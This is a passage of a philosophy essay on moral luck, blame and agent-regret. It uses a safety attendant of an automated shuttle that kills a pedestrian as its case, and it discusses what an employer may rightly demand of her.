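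Enoch partly anticipates the point about institutions. In *Tort Liability and Taking Responsibility* (2014), he asks whether a society would lack anything if it replaced lawsuits with an insurance-like fund. He tentatively answers that it could lose one way of taking responsibility, but that other ways might be enough. Maciej Juzaszek goes further in *Tort liability without taking responsibility* (Jagiellonian University), arguing that taking responsibility is irrelevant to liability for damages. In the attendant's case, it seems right to separate them. The insurer can pay, and she can still visit the widow, who may want to hear from the person who was there.

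### What an employer may demand

An employer might want its attendants to take responsibility, especially if this draws attention away from the company. Whether it may demand this depends on which sense of "taking responsibility" it means. Goetze (2021), in *Moral entanglement*, distinguishes three: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling obligations.

The employer may insist that the attendant meet her existing obligations, such as calling an ambulance and writing an honest report. It may not ask her to accept fault, because she did nothing wrong. A signed admission of fault would be false, and the employer could later use it against her. The attendant may choose whether to take on new obligations, such as making a personal apology to the widow or contributing to the funeral. Enoch describes taking responsibility as an act of will, and Wolf compares it to generosity, so neither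 description fits if she does it to keep her job.

Employers ask staff to apologise for things that aren't their fault, and nobody objects when a hotel receptionist says sorry about the weather. Asking the attendant to express the company's sympathy would be similar. But if she apologises in her own name after a death, people may well take it as an admission of fault, and she has much more to lose than the receptionist.

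People can also be under pressure when nobody has given them an order. In *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, Mason (2023) argues that a person's sense of what she is responsible for depends partly on what society expects of people like her, and that these expectations can be unjust. Her main example is mothers, who often face demands that nobody could meet and then feel guilty for failing. She distinguishes this guilt from the "powerless responsibility" a parent feels for a depressed child after doing everything possible to help. She considers that feeling a healthy part of loving the child.

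A company could easily create the unhealthy kind, though Mason isn't writing about employers. Suppose it tells its attendants that they are the guardians of everyone on the path and that no accident will happen as long as they care enough. This might make them more attentive, but it would also give them a standard they can't meet, and an attendant who believed the company would blame herself for the swerve. In a related habit that Mason calls "fake agency", people with little power tell themselves a story in which they are in charge. The drone supervisors who felt more responsible when they had several useless options may have been doing something similar on a small scale.

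The employer should act more like the lorry driver's friends. Wolf observes that even when a driver is right to feel dreadful, other people should try to ease the feeling by pointing out how much was luck. The employer can show the attendant the 0.7-second calculation. It can also tell the widow plainly that the attendant did her job, which may help the attendant more than any counselling the company pays for.

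### Two attendants, one death

Luck raises a harder problem when the supervisor did something wrong. Suppose two attendants on identical shuttles each read a phone for eight seconds while approaching a crossing. The first crossing is empty, but at the second, the sensors miss a woman in plain view and the shuttle kills her. An attentive attendant would have stopped in time. Only the second attendant can be to blame for a death, but does she deserve more blame overall?

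Many philosophers deny that luck can change how much blame a person deserves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Nagel began his article on the subject with Kant's remark that a good will would shine like a jewel even if it achieved nothing. If luck can't make a good will better, it presumably can't make a careless one worse. Enoch and Andrei Marmor also reject moral luck, as the title of their paper, *The Case Against Moral Luck*, indicates.

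Wolf agrees that equal fault deserves equal blame, but thinks this leaves something out. She imagines two truck drivers who have both neglected their brakes. One kills a child, has nightmares and can't drive for weeks. The other reads about the death in the newspaper, books a brake check and drives to work the same day. We would be appalled if the first driver reacted like the second, and we would worry about the second driver's mental health if he reacted like the first. Wolf argues that the two are equally at fault, but only the first has a death to respond to. There is also no exact amount of guilt that fits a given fault, so how badly people feel can reasonably depend on other things too.

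Wolf complicates her example by saying that the neglected brakes raised the risk of an accident by ten per cent. If so, of every 11 accidents involving drivers with neglected brakes, ten would have happened with good brakes too, so the chance that the first driver's neglect made the difference is only about 9 per cent. He has good reason for agent-regret, but unlike the attendant whose shuttle killed the woman, he probably isn't to blame for the death at all.

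Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin give a different argument against moral luck. Nagel thinks that a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own has nothing to blame himself for, but that a driver who was slightly careless has reason to blame himself greatly. They reply that no driver is entirely without fault, because everyone who takes a car out knowingly puts others at risk. Fault comes in degrees, from almost none to a great deal, and they argue that it would be absurd if luck made no difference to the blame of a driver without fault but an enormous difference once he was even slightly at fault.

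A defender of moral luck could avoid the absurdity by holding that a bad outcome adds more to what someone must answer for when the fault is worse. If someone died, an attendant who had glanced at a bird for a second would have a little more to answer for, and one who had read her phone for eight seconds would have a lot more. This answers the argument against moral luck but gives no positive reason to accept it.

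Luck can still affect whether someone is guilty when the charge doesn't depend on a death. Endangerment, to which Vasquez pleaded guilty, requires that someone was in danger. The attendant with the empty crossing put nobody at risk, so she couldn't be guilty of it, even though she didn't know the crossing was empty. Her employer doesn't face the same limit. Its two recordings show the same eight seconds, and if it dismisses only the attendant whose shuttle killed someone, it keeps another who is just as likely to miss the next person on the crossing.
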